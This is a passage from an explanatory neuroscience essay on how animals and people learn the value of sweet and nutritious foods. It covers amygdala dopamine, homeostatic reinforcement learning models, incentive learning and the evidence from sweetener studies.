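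The response was also much larger on the left side of the brain than on the right. Cutting the vagus nerve on just one side of the body, left or right, roughly halved the response, so the nerve carries much of the signal but does not seem to cause the asymmetry. Scans of people show a response in the same small region, the left anterior basolateral amygdala. Scans of 13 men showed dopamine release there after they finished a milkshake, and scans of 38 volunteers showed more activity there after they drank glucose. Neither set of scans shows that people learned to prefer a flavour because of the signal.

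In mice, dopamine in the anterior basolateral amygdala is enough to create a flavour preference without nutrients. The team gave mice two non-caloric drinks and paired one with stimulation of the dopamine fibres in this region, starting 20 seconds after each lick. The mice came to prefer that drink. The same stimulation in four other regions did not create a preference. In a separate experiment, the team silenced the amygdala neurons that carry a common type of dopamine receptor. The mice could no longer learn which flavour came with glucose, although they still drank Ensure normally.

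### Why the response to sucralose shrinks

If the amygdala helps to store the value of a taste, its response to a sweetener should weaken as the mouse learns that no nutrients follow. Grove and colleagues tested this by imaging individual neurons in the anterior basolateral amygdala while thirsty mice drank sucrose, sucralose or water. The mice drank in five-second turns and received each liquid on a different day. Sucrose and sucralose produced very similar responses, and the response to sucrose peaked about three seconds after the first lick, before much information could have arrived from the gut. When the team instead infused sucrose into the stomach, activity in these neurons rose slowly. Over a single session of drinking, the response to sucralose shrank but the response to sucrose did not.

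The team concludes that nutrients strengthen the response to tastes that come with calories. This may well be right, but several other processes could produce the same pattern.

One is *sensory-specific satiety*, in which a person or animal enjoys a flavour less as they keep consuming it. Ayyad and Kim (2026), in *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing*, review evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also responds less to that flavour. Repetition alone should have weakened the mouse's response to sucrose too, since the two drinks were matched for sweetness. But nutrients might offset the effect of repetition. The response to sucralose would then fade as it does for any repeated flavour, while the gut signal sustained the response to sucrose, and the mouse need not have learned anything about sucralose.

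Thirst is another possible explanation. The mice had gone 18 to 24 hours without water before drinking. The sucralose solution was more than 99% water, whereas the sucrose solution was 32% sugar and would have relieved thirst less well. Sucralose could therefore have lost some of its appeal once the mice were no longer thirsty. Water did not activate these neurons late in the session either, which fits this explanation.

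The mice's training could also matter. They had spent three sessions licking sucrose whenever they heard a tone, so they expected sugar when they got sucralose. A falling response would then reflect learning, but perhaps only about what to expect after the tone. Sucrose may also have kept its effect because nutrients were in the gut at that moment, without any change in the stored value of the taste.

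Recalibration is a lasting change, so it should persist the next day. Researchers could test for it then by giving the mice a few licks of sucralose, measuring their response before any signal from the gut could arrive, and comparing it with the response of equally thirsty mice tasting sucralose for the first time. Without such a test, the decline only suggests recalibration, and the silencing experiments are better evidence that these neurons take part in learning.

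### Which flavour gets the credit

When a reward arrives late, a learner has to work out which earlier event produced it. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. A rat can lick six or seven times a second, so it can lick about 300 times during a 48-second delay. It may also hear a noise, move around the cage or try another food in that time.

Timing limits which tastes a nutrient signal can affect. In a pilot study, Grove and colleagues gave mice a flavoured drink for ten minutes and infused glucose only after the mice had stopped licking. They learned no preference for the flavour. The team infers from this that flavour and nutrient signals must overlap. The signals usually do overlap in an ordinary meal, because nutrients from the first mouthfuls arrive while the animal is still tasting the same food. The brain therefore doesn't need to match each nutrient to the exact mouthful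 that supplied it. Learning should be less reliable when an animal switches foods quickly, since nutrients from one could arrive while it is tasting the next. The pilot study tested only one arrangement, so it doesn't show how long the gap between flavour and glucose can be before mice stop learning.

Learning rules often represent this requirement with a *trace*, a number for how strongly the memory of an event is still active:

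change in value = learning rate × error × trace.

Suppose the trace is 1 while a flavour is in the mouth and 0.1 ten minutes later. A nutrient signal that arrives after those ten minutes will change the flavour's value a tenth as much as the same signal arriving during drinking.

The kind of cue also matters. Animals readily learn to lick a flavoured drink that triggers a nutrient infusion into the stomach, but they do not learn to press a lever for the same infusion. They come to prefer a place where they received infused nutrients only if they also had something to taste or feel in the mouth there. The sweet-blind mice that learned which side of the cage had held sugar fit this pattern, because they drank on that side. The brain seems to connect nutrients with sensations from the mouth by default, which rules out most irrelevant events as possible causes before learning begins.

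This default does not prevent animals from learning to press levers for food, since they taste the food as soon as it reaches the mouth. Grove and colleagues suggest that the dopamine pathway to the amygdala links flavours to nutrients over minutes, and that a faster pathway to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, then links those flavours to sights, sounds and places. This faster learning requires dopamine to arrive within a few seconds of the cue. When mice drank Ensure, dopamine in the accumbens peaked almost at once and then fell, while dopamine in the amygdala climbed for about a minute and stayed high.

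Both constraints are rules of thumb, and the standard experiment exploits them. The mouse comes to value the grape drink, which contains no glucose, because glucose reaches its gut while it tastes grape.

### A signal that teaches but does not reward

Mice did not learn to work for the same amygdala stimulation that made them prefer a flavour. Grove and colleagues gave mice two levers for an hour a day over three days, one of which triggered five seconds of stimulation. The mice did not come to favour that lever, and stimulation did not change how much they ate. This dopamine fits the earlier definition of a reward poorly, because it does not strengthen whatever behaviour came before it. It changes the value of a flavour, and that value then guides behaviour.

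Animals will work to stimulate some of the nerve cells that carry signals from the gut. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers used light to activate vagal neurons that serve the upper gut. Animals repeatedly triggered the light when it activated neurons on the right side of the body, and they preferred the place where they received it. Dopamine also rose in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum. Activating the equivalent neurons on the left had none of these effects.

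Delay could explain why animals will work for this stimulation but not for infused nutrients, since light acts on the vagal neurons immediately and nutrients take time to reach the gut. But it does not explain why mice ignored the amygdala lever, which also worked immediately. More likely, gut signals spread from the vagus to several brain circuits, and the circuit through the amygdala changes flavour values without rewarding actions directly.

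If an animal will work for a signal, it can learn to trigger that signal for its own sake. A mouse has no such incentive to trigger the amygdala signal when there is nothing to taste, so this check is partly protected from the pressure that makes other proxies unreliable. But a false signal can still raise the value of a flavour, as it did for the non-caloric drink.

### The disagreement over the striatum

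Many researchers had assumed that dopamine in the striatum teaches animals which flavours are nutritious. Earlier studies had found that sugar raised dopamine in mice that could not taste it, and that glucose infused into the portal vein raised dopamine in the striatum. But Grove and colleagues saw no dopamine response in the dorsal or lower striatum when they infused Ensure into the stomach. After mice drank Ensure normally, dopamine in the dorsal striatum rose by about 1%, which may be the response the earlier studies measured.

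In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) infused a mixture of fat and sugar into the stomachs of six mice with intact vagus nerves and six whose vagus nerves they had cut below the diaphragm. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose immediately in the intact mice and did not change in the others. Water had no effect in either group, so stretching of the stomach cannot explain the rise. The result was the same whether the mice had eaten or fasted.

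This directly conflicts with Grove and colleagues' recordings, and there is no obvious explanation in the methods. Both teams infused liquid at the same rate and placed their probes at nearly the same coordinates. Onimus and colleagues used a different version of the dopamine sensor, and their mixture supplied more of its energy as fat than Ensure does. Either difference might affect the size of a response, but would less obviously explain why one team found a clear response and the other found none.

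Cutting the vagus also affects more than the nutrient response. The operated mice had dopamine neurons that were less active even at rest, a smaller dopamine response to cocaine, and no preference for a place where they had used a running wheel. The loss of the nutrient response could therefore be part of a general dampening of the dopamine system. Onimus and colleagues add that the gut may adapt after the surgery. These problems limit what we can conclude from the operated mice, but they don't account for the nutrient response in intact mice.

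Even if nutrients release dopamine in the striatum, that dopamine may not teach the flavour preference. Onimus and colleagues tested how hard mice would work for food and whether they learned where to find it, but did not run the experiment with two flavours and infused nutrients. Their operated mice pressed a lever about as often as intact mice when one press brought a pellet, but less often when each pellet required five. This looks more like a loss of motivation than a failure to learn.

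Grove and colleagues tested whether striatal dopamine can teach a flavour preference. Stimulating dopamine fibres in the accumbens did not create a preference, and stimulating them in the dorsal striatum lowered preference for the paired flavour from 61% to 37%. But the stimulation began 20 seconds after each lick, a delay that suits the slow amygdala pathway and is probably too long for the accumbens. Dopamine in the accumbens could also be necessary for this learning without being sufficient. Grove and colleagues cite two rat studies by Touzani, Bodnar and Sclafani. One found that dopamine receptors in the accumbens were critical for acquiring a nutrient-based flavour preference, though not for expressing it later. The other found that blocking the same class of receptors in the amygdala also impaired learning.

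The evidence for the amygdala is therefore strong, and stronger than the evidence against the striatum. Recording from both regions in the same mice, using both teams' infusions, would help settle whether the striatum responds. Blocking dopamine in the accumbens while those mice learned would test whether the response matters for learning.

### Learning about poison

Animals also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows a meal. Carter (2025) contrasts this *conditioned taste aversion* with the many kinds of learning that need close timing. In an experiment reported by Neuroscience News, mice learned to avoid a flavoured drink after a single episode of sickness that began 30 minutes after they drank it. The brain can form such associations over delays of hours.

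Learning to avoid a flavour that is followed by illness does not depend on the dopamine neurons required for nutrient learning. Grove and colleagues let mice drink a flavoured sucrose solution and, ten minutes after the first lick, injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea-like illness. Silencing the midbrain dopamine neurons during training did not prevent the aversion, and neither did silencing the amygdala neurons required for flavour-nutrient learning.

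A different circuit seems to solve the timing problem. Neurons in the hindbrain that make a molecule called CGRP send illness signals to the central amygdala, next to the basolateral amygdala. According to The Transmitter, these neurons reactivate cells that had responded to the new flavour, so those cells can be active during illness even after the flavour has left the mouth. The researchers were still testing whether this reactivation causes the aversion. Ivan de Araujo, whose team had trained the sweet-blind mice, told The Transmitter that it would be interesting to see whether something similar happens when animals learn good things about food.

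The difference in timing makes some sense. An animal gets a nutrient signal at almost every meal, so it can learn gradually, but it may not survive repeated poisonings, and illness can take hours to appear. Novelty also helps the animal identify which food made it ill. A new flavour can become aversive after one illness, much more readily than a familiar one.

A non-caloric sweetener normally supplies no nutrients and causes no illness. A mouse can learn from the missing nutrients only to the extent that it expected them, which limits how much value the taste can lose.

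### Why the correction can be partial

An invented example shows how the limit arises. Suppose that sweetness is worth 0.4 to a mouse innately and another 0.4 because sweet drinks have supplied nutrients in the past. The mouse now drinks a sweetener with no nutrients, and only the learned part can change. With a learning rate of 0.3, the rule is

new learned value = old learned value + 0.3 × (nutrient reward − old learned value).

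The nutrient reward is zero, so each drink reduces the learned value to 70% of its previous level. The value starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 after one drink and to 0.4 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.07, after five.

| Drinks without nutrients | Innate value | Learned value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
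| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The sweetener has lost 83% of its learned value but only 42% of its total value. More drinks will bring the total closer to 0.40 but never below it. If plain water is worth 0.10, the mouse will keep choosing the sweetener over water indefinitely, even though it has almost fully learned that the nutrients are missing. It will choose a sugary drink still worth 0.80 over the sweetener if it can tell the two apart. A mouse can therefore strongly prefer sugar to sweetener and still have a lasting attraction to the sweetener.

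The example assumes that experience cannot change the innate part. Tan and colleagues' silencing experiment supports separating the two parts, but it does not show that the innate part is fixed. If learning acted on the whole 0.80, five drinks would reduce it to 0.13, and the mouse would barely prefer the sweetener to water. Long tests of sweetener against water, with no sugar available, could help show whether the innate part changes.

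Even if the innate part of a sweet taste's value is fixed, illness can still lower the total by adding a negative value. If an aversion were worth −0.60, the sweetener's total after five drinks would fall from 0.47 to −0.13, and the mouse would avoid it.

The correction can also be partial because the same taste is only sometimes followed by nutrients. Suppose the mouse cannot tell the sweetener from sugar and alternates between them, and each sugary drink supplies a nutrient reward of 0.40. The learned value then settles into a cycle, at about 0.24 after sugar and 0.16 after sweetener. This is too low for the sugar and too high for the sweetener, and further experience will not correct it. A mouse that could detect a slight difference, as Myers and colleagues' rats did between glucose and fructose, could keep the full learned value for sugar while the sweetener's fell towards zero.

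## Reward computed from bodily need

A food's value also changes with the body's needs, even when the animal has not misjudged the food. In one form of this, called *alliesthesia*, the same taste becomes more or less pleasant as need rises and falls. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of seawater, which normally tastes nasty but is rewarding to someone short of sodium. In some experiments, the value changes before the animal tastes the food again.

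### Reward as a fall in drive

Reinforcement learning theories explain how animals learn to repeat rewarded behaviour, but they usually don't explain what makes an outcome rewarding. Theories of homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits, explain what the body needs but not how an animal learns to get it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined these theories by defining reward in terms of the body's needs.

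They describe the body's state, H, as a list of regulated quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal level, or *set point*, h*. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

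In a simple example, one quantity has a set point of 10, and drive is the squared distance from that set point (n = 2 and m = 1). A helping of food adds 2 units.

| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At state 9 the food moves the animal from 1 unit below the set point to 1 unit above it, so the reward is zero. At state 10 the same food is a punishment, even though the animal has learned nothing new about it.

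One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If n and m are both 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 4 units short of food and lacks nothing else gets a reward of 2 from a 2-unit helping. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same helping reduces its drive only from 5 to about 3.6, so the reward falls to about 1.4.

This kind of reward is hard to exploit. An animal can't profit by starving itself in order to enjoy a meal, because moving away from the set point costs as much as moving back earns. In the squared-distance example, going from 10 down to 6 costs 16 and returning earns 16. If delay reduces the later reward to nine tenths of its value, the round trip loses 1.6. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result for any route that ends at the set point:

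total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive,

where γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The starting drive is fixed, so the route with the most reward is also the one with the least drive along the way. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, add that the best route need not be direct. A fever takes body temperature away from its usual level but helps to clear an infection, which can reduce the total deviation over time.

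### Estimating a food before it takes effect

The proof assumes that the animal is rewarded for what the food really does, but the food's effect comes too late for that. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste and other sensations from the mouth to form an estimate, K̂, of the true effect, K. The reward depends on the estimate:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂),

while the body's state changes by K. The estimate may come from evolution or from earlier learning. It would explain why dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, without waiting for digestion.

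A non-caloric sweetener makes K̂ larger than K. Suppose an animal at state 6 tastes one and estimates that it supplies 2 units. The predicted reward is 16 − 4 = 12, but the sweetener supplies nothing, so the drive stays at 16 and the next drink also gives a reward of 12. Real food would give 12 for the first helping, 4 for the second and −4 for the third, so the animal would stop after two helpings with a total reward of 16, equal to its initial drive. Five drinks of sweetener would give a total of 60 and leave the animal as hungry as before. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin to this kind of overestimate, and note that their result holds only if the estimates are unbiased.

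Greater need makes the error more harmful. At state 4, the same sweetener has a predicted reward of 20. Recomputing reward from need does not correct a wrong estimate, and a hungrier animal will act on that estimate more eagerly.

The animal also needs time to notice when a food starts to supply less. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a lever that delivered 1 gram of food per press and then only 0.125 grams. The simulated animal waited as long as usual before pressing, found itself still short of food, and pressed in a burst until it reached the set point. It then settled into a steady rate suited to the smaller portions. The model predicts this burst, whereas older theories of homeostasis predict only a shift to a new rate.

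Their model offers a second explanation for overeating. Very palatable food might carry a bonus, T, that does not depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

If need is measured as squared distance from the set point, adding a bonus T to the reward for a helping that supplies K units has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, if T is 8 and K is 2, the effective set point rises from 10 to 12. An animal at 10 would ordinarily get a reward of −4 for eating another helping, but with the bonus it gets 4, so it eats.

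The two explanations predict different responses to sweeteners. An overestimate should matter less as the animal approaches its set point, and in the example it is worth nothing at state 9. A bonus would be worth the same whether the animal was hungry or full, and since K is zero, no amount of drinking would reduce it. Mice with free access to food still drink sweetener, so some of its attraction probably doesn't depend on hunger. Like the bonus, the innate part of a sweet taste's value doesn't depend on hunger.

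### Food that bypasses the mouth

If reward depends on an estimate made in the mouth, then food or water delivered past the mouth should satisfy a need without being rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin support this with an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group began pecking the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst faded. The second group showed no interest in it, even though water quenched thirst equally well by either route.

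The flavour experiments are harder to reconcile with the model. Mice come to prefer a flavour paired with glucose infused into the stomach, so signals from beyond the mouth must be able to change a taste's value. The model does fit the finding that animals do not learn to press a lever for infused nutrients alone. Its reward formula seems to describe what strengthens an action better than what teaches an animal about a flavour.

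Keramati and Gutkin say that experience can bring the estimate closer to a food's true value. But in their simulations of McFarland's experiment, they simply set the estimate to the true amount for water in the mouth and to zero for water in the stomach. The estimate could instead be learned with the rule used earlier for the value of a taste. With the same learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for a sweetener falls from 2 to 1.4 after one drink and to about 0.34 after five. At state 6, the predicted reward falls from 12 to 9.2 and then to 2.6.

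### A cue for salt becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new bodily need could change a learned value without further learning. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. One metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat received a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A different lever and sound came before a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

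The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state they had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active. The researchers did not deliver the salt solution again until later that day, and the rats now reacted to it mostly with the licking movements they make to pleasant tastes. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the rats were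 much less attracted to the salt lever.

A learner that stores only a single value for each cue could not do this. The salt lever's stored value was negative, and the rats had received no salt in their new state to raise it. They must have stored something about what the lever predicted, probably the taste of salt, and combined it with their present need. The homeostatic formula gives the right pattern. If the salt provides 2 units of sodium, its reward is −4 for a rat at the set point of 10 units and +12 for a rat at 6 units, although both rats predict the same salt.

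Some other models struggle with the change of sign. If need only multiplies a stored value, a negative value stays negative however great the need. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds a term for the body's current state:

value now = learned value + log κ,

leaving aside any later rewards. In the state where the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the learned value is −2 and the deficiency raises κ to 100, the value becomes about 2.6. But κ must then apply to salt in particular, because the sugar lever did not become more attractive. In the homeostatic model this follows automatically, since sugar supplies no sodium. That model has a problem of its own, however. The version in which needs compete predicts that a severe lack of sodium should make sugar less rewarding, and the rats approached the sugar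 lever as much as before. With only 12 rats, a small drop would have been easy to miss.

The experiment has other limits. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to like the sugar lever may have made the rats more readily find another metal lever attractive. The rats may also have had relevant experience, since ordinary food contains a little salt and they could have been slightly short of sodium at times. But they would have had to generalise a long way from that experience to a salt solution that had always disgusted them.

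It is less clear how the brain makes the change. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. The salt cue and the deficiency together raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens much more than the deficiency alone. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that midbrain dopamine neurons also respond to salt according to the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens left salt appetite intact. Dopamine there may reflect salt's new value without being needed to produce it, although the blocking experiment tested salt consumption rather than approach to a salt cue.

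### When the animal has to taste the food again

Animals often fail to make this kind of adjustment when they have to work for the food. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured solution of sugar or starch. Before training, half the rats had drunk the solution while thirsty and half had drunk it after free access to water. The researchers then tested the rats with a lever that delivered nothing, so their pressing depended on what they already knew. Half of each group were thirsty during this test.

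| First drank the solution | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

The figures are lever presses as a percentage of those in the last training session. Losing their thirst reduced pressing only in rats that had already drunk the solution when they were not thirsty. Rats without that experience still pressed at 107% when they were no longer thirsty. This was higher than the scores of the thirsty rats, but with eight rats in each group the difference was not statistically reliable.

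Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. An animal learns what a food is worth in a given state only by consuming it in that state. In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues trained rats to earn one solution by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had previously drunk while not thirsty. So they had learned the value of a particular drink and used it to choose between actions.

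*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews results for hunger, warmth and sex that are similar to those for thirst. Rats trained to press for food when full do not immediately press more when they become hungry. Another example may be Tellez and colleagues' mice, which shifted from sweetener towards glucose after experiencing glucose while hungry.

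Burton and Balleine explain the contrast with the salt experiment by distinguishing two kinds of behaviour. When a cue predicts an outcome, an animal's response to the cue changes directly with need. Actions that the animal takes to obtain an outcome depend on a separate value, which it learns from how the outcome feels when consumed. This also applies to actions for salt, since Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats newly short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

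The line between built-in and learned responses is less sharp than the salt experiment might suggest. Burton and Balleine describe rat pups that did not look for food when hungry unless they had previously eaten while hungry, so even the connection between hunger and food may need some experience to develop.

### Fixed circuits and a learning system

Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain with future AI systems in mind, explains both sets of results by dividing the brain into two systems. His "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns during the animal's life. His "Steering Subsystem" consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely fixed by the genes, and supplies the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

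The fixed circuits can't contain knowledge of metal levers, because rats did not encounter them during their evolution. Byrnes proposes that the learning system sends these circuits simple predictions about the body, such as whether salt is about to reach the mouth. A fixed rule can then combine the prediction with the body's state, supplying reward if sodium is low and salt is coming. In the salt experiment, the lever produced the same prediction before and after the injections, but the fixed circuits responded to it differently.

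Byrnes suggests that these bodily predictions are strong only when the outcome is close. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Lopez and colleagues' rats had to press the lever, go to an opening in the wall and push through a flap before they could drink. When those rats were at the lever, their prediction of drinking may have been too weak for the fixed circuits to respond. The learning system also has a general estimate of value that covers actions taken longer before the outcome, but the rats had trained that estimate while thirsty and had to update it through experience.

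An observation from Balleine's earlier work supports this. Rats trained while hungry and then tested when full pressed the lever often, but did not then open the flap where the food used to arrive. Being full affected only the action closer to eating. The smell of food near the flap could have contributed, although later experiments found that tasting the food again mattered less for actions closer to the outcome. Burton and Balleine's distinction does not by itself predict a difference between two actions that both lead to food.

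Anthony Dickinson, one of the psychologists who developed the idea of incentive learning, ate watermelon one afternoon in Sicily, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for watermelon and felt no nausea until he saw it on the stalls.

In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, rats newly short of sodium pressed a lever more without tasting salt water again. The increase was the same whether the lever had previously produced the salt water or had produced plain water while the salt water arrived for free. Byrnes, whose account the increase at first seems to contradict, suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this expectation motivated them to take whatever action was available. This is plausible, but behaviour is indirect evidence about brain circuits, and Byrnes accepts that several explanations can fit the same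 result.

### Changed needs and wrong predictions

A change in need and a wrong prediction about a food call for different corrections.

| Mechanism | A changed need | A wrong prediction about a food |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing reward from need | Corrects it at once, at least for an outcome that seems close | Leaves it in place |
| Flavour-nutrient learning | Does not correct it directly | Corrects it gradually |
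| Incentive learning | Corrects the value of an action once the animal has consumed the food in the new state | Passes on a correction once the food's taste has lost its value |

Burton and Balleine report that after illness has made a food aversive, rats do not reduce their efforts to obtain it until they taste it again. The illness has already changed their response to the taste, and tasting the food again lets that change affect how hard they work for it. Similarly, the nutrient signal has to lower the value of sucralose's taste before tasting it can reduce a mouse's efforts to obtain it. The mouse would then soon adjust, because it tastes the drink each time it earns one.

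## Where the body's checks fail

Mice with plenty of food still choose a sweetener over water, although they prefer sugar when they can get it. Many people likewise keep buying diet drinks for years.

Correction can fail in three ways. A taste may lose some of its value but keep enough to stay attractive. The signal that should correct the taste's value may be misleading. Or a substance may act directly on the brain's learning signals, regardless of what the mouth and gut detect. Most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from rodents. The human evidence comes mainly from brain scans, taste ratings and diet trials, and is less consistent.

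### Sweeteners keep part of their appeal

Sweeteners may stay attractive to rodents because part of a sweet taste's value is innate and learning cannot change it. Tan and colleagues' mice kept this innate attraction even when they could not learn to prefer sugar. Sweetness also affects the reward system before the body has absorbed anything. *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* (Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which both sugar and sweetener raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of sham-fed animals, whose food drains out of the body before they can absorb it.

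Researchers can't silence gut cells in human volunteers, so they have mostly compared brain responses to sugar and sweetener. For *Sucrose activates human taste pathways differently from artificial sweetener*, Frank and colleagues (2008) gave 12 women a 10% sucrose solution and a matched sucralose solution during functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen as an indirect measure of nerve activity. The women could not tell the two apart. Both solutions activated the brain's main taste pathway, but sucrose caused a stronger response in several areas, including the striatum. Activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain was related to the taste's pleasantness only for sucrose. However, Frank told Scientific American that sucralose produced the stronger connection between taste areas.

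These were responses to tasting, so they do not show that a signal from the gut had corrected the taste. The tongue may already respond differently to sugar and sucralose. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* (Long, Milbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes two sensing pathways that respond to caloric sugars without the sweet receptor. It also reviews an experiment in which maltodextrin, a carbohydrate much less sweet than glucose, produced a similar pattern of brain activity to glucose.

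Twelve people is also a small sample. *A Systematic Review and Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis of fMRI Studies* (Roberts, Giesbrecht and colleagues, 2020) found that imaging studies of sugar conflict and that most had few participants. Mainetto and colleagues added to the conflict when they scanned 27 people, selected from 99 because they could barely tell a supermarket's ordinary lemonade from its diet version. Their brains responded very similarly to the two drinks.

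The difference may be clearer after people swallow a whole drink. In *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, Smeets, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave 30 young adults half a litre of a different drink on each of six days. One drink was water and five were equally sweet flavoured waters, one of which contained 25 grams of sucrose. Half an hour after the sucrose drink, blood flow in the ventral tegmental area was about 8% lower than after water, sucralose or monk fruit extract. Only sucrose raised blood glucose and insulin.

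The human body therefore seems to detect whether it has received sugar. However, the team had expected blood flow in the hypothalamus to fall after sucrose, and it did not differ between drinks. Tate & Lyle, an ingredients company, made the drinks and employs one of the researchers. The experiment measured reactions to single drinks, so it could not show whether people came to value any of them less.

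Griffioen-Roose, Smeets and colleagues tested that directly in *Effect of Replacing Sugar with Non-Caloric Sweeteners in Beverages* (2013). Forty people came to the laboratory for breakfast on weekdays after fasting overnight. For four weeks they had a soft drink sweetened with sugar on some days and sucralose on others. For another four weeks they had a yoghurt drink, also in two versions. They had each version ten times, with a coloured label that identified the version but not what was in it. The sugary soft drink supplied 160 kilocalories to men and 120 to women, while the sucralose version supplied none.

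The team expected the sucralose soft drink to lose value. Before and after each four-week period, they measured which version people chose, how much they liked and wanted each one, how much they drank, and how filling they expected it to be. None of these measures showed that the sucralose version had lost value relative to the sugar version. People liked the sugar version more, but they had done so from the start, so they could not have learned that preference from the experiment. In the 18 people who had brain scans, responses to the soft drinks changed in a few brain areas, but the team advises caution about these results.

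One explanation is that ten drinks are few compared with a lifetime of sweet food. In the invented example of a mouse drinking sweetener, each drink removed 30% of the taste's remaining learned value. At that rate, ten drinks would leave about 3% (0.7¹⁰), a change the team could hardly have missed. If each drink removed 1%, ten would leave about 90%, and the team might not have detected the difference in a group of 40 people.

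The missing energy may also have been hard to notice. People's hunger fell by about the same amount after either version of a drink, and they waited about as long before eating again. The two versions also had the same flavour and people drank them in a mixed order, so each sugary drink could have restored some of the value that the flavour had lost. The result shows that people can still like a familiar sweet drink after a month of drinking both versions, but it doesn't show that they would after years of drinking only the sweetener version.

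### Meals, mismatches and beliefs

Even a learner that responds fully to the nutrient signal will come to value the wrong foods if the signal is misleading. MDG, the glucose-like molecule that enters gut cells without supplying energy, misleads mice. Ordinary meals may also mislead people. When someone drinks diet cola with a burger, they taste the cola while nutrients from the burger reach the gut. The calorie-free drink could then gain value from nutrients it did not supply, as in the standard flavour-nutrient experiment. This is an inference from mice, and people might be better at linking nutrients to the food that supplied them, but it would help explain why diet drinks stay attractive.

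The body's response to energy can also depend on how sweet the food was. In *Integration of sweet taste and metabolism determines carbohydrate reward*, Veldhuizen, Babbs and colleagues (2017) used sucralose to vary sweetness and tasteless maltodextrin to vary energy independently. In their main experiment, people who could not detect the maltodextrin drank five new flavours six times each. A given flavour contained the same amount of energy all six times. The researchers then scanned the participants' brains as they tasted calorie-free versions. According to the team's notes on its imaging data, each flavour was about as sweet as a drink containing 70 kilocalories of sugar.

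| Energy in the drink (kcal) | Energy its sweetness would suggest (kcal) | Difference (kcal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −70 |
| 37.5 | 70 | −32.5 |
| 75 | 70 | +5 |
| 112.5 | 70 | +42.5 |
| 150 | 70 | +80 |

Some drinks with less energy produced a larger metabolic response than drinks with more, and people later liked their flavours more and had a stronger brain response to them. If people learned only from energy, they should have come to like the flavour of the 150-kilocalorie drink most. Metabolic responses were also greater when sweetness was in proportion to energy.

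This is a bigger problem for the check than for sweetness as a proxy. Sweetness seems to have altered the metabolic response that should have shown how much energy arrived, so people may learn less than they should from a drink with much more energy than its taste suggests. The evidence is still thin. Small, Yeomans and colleagues, from the same team, list only nine participants for a version of the experiment with three energy levels.

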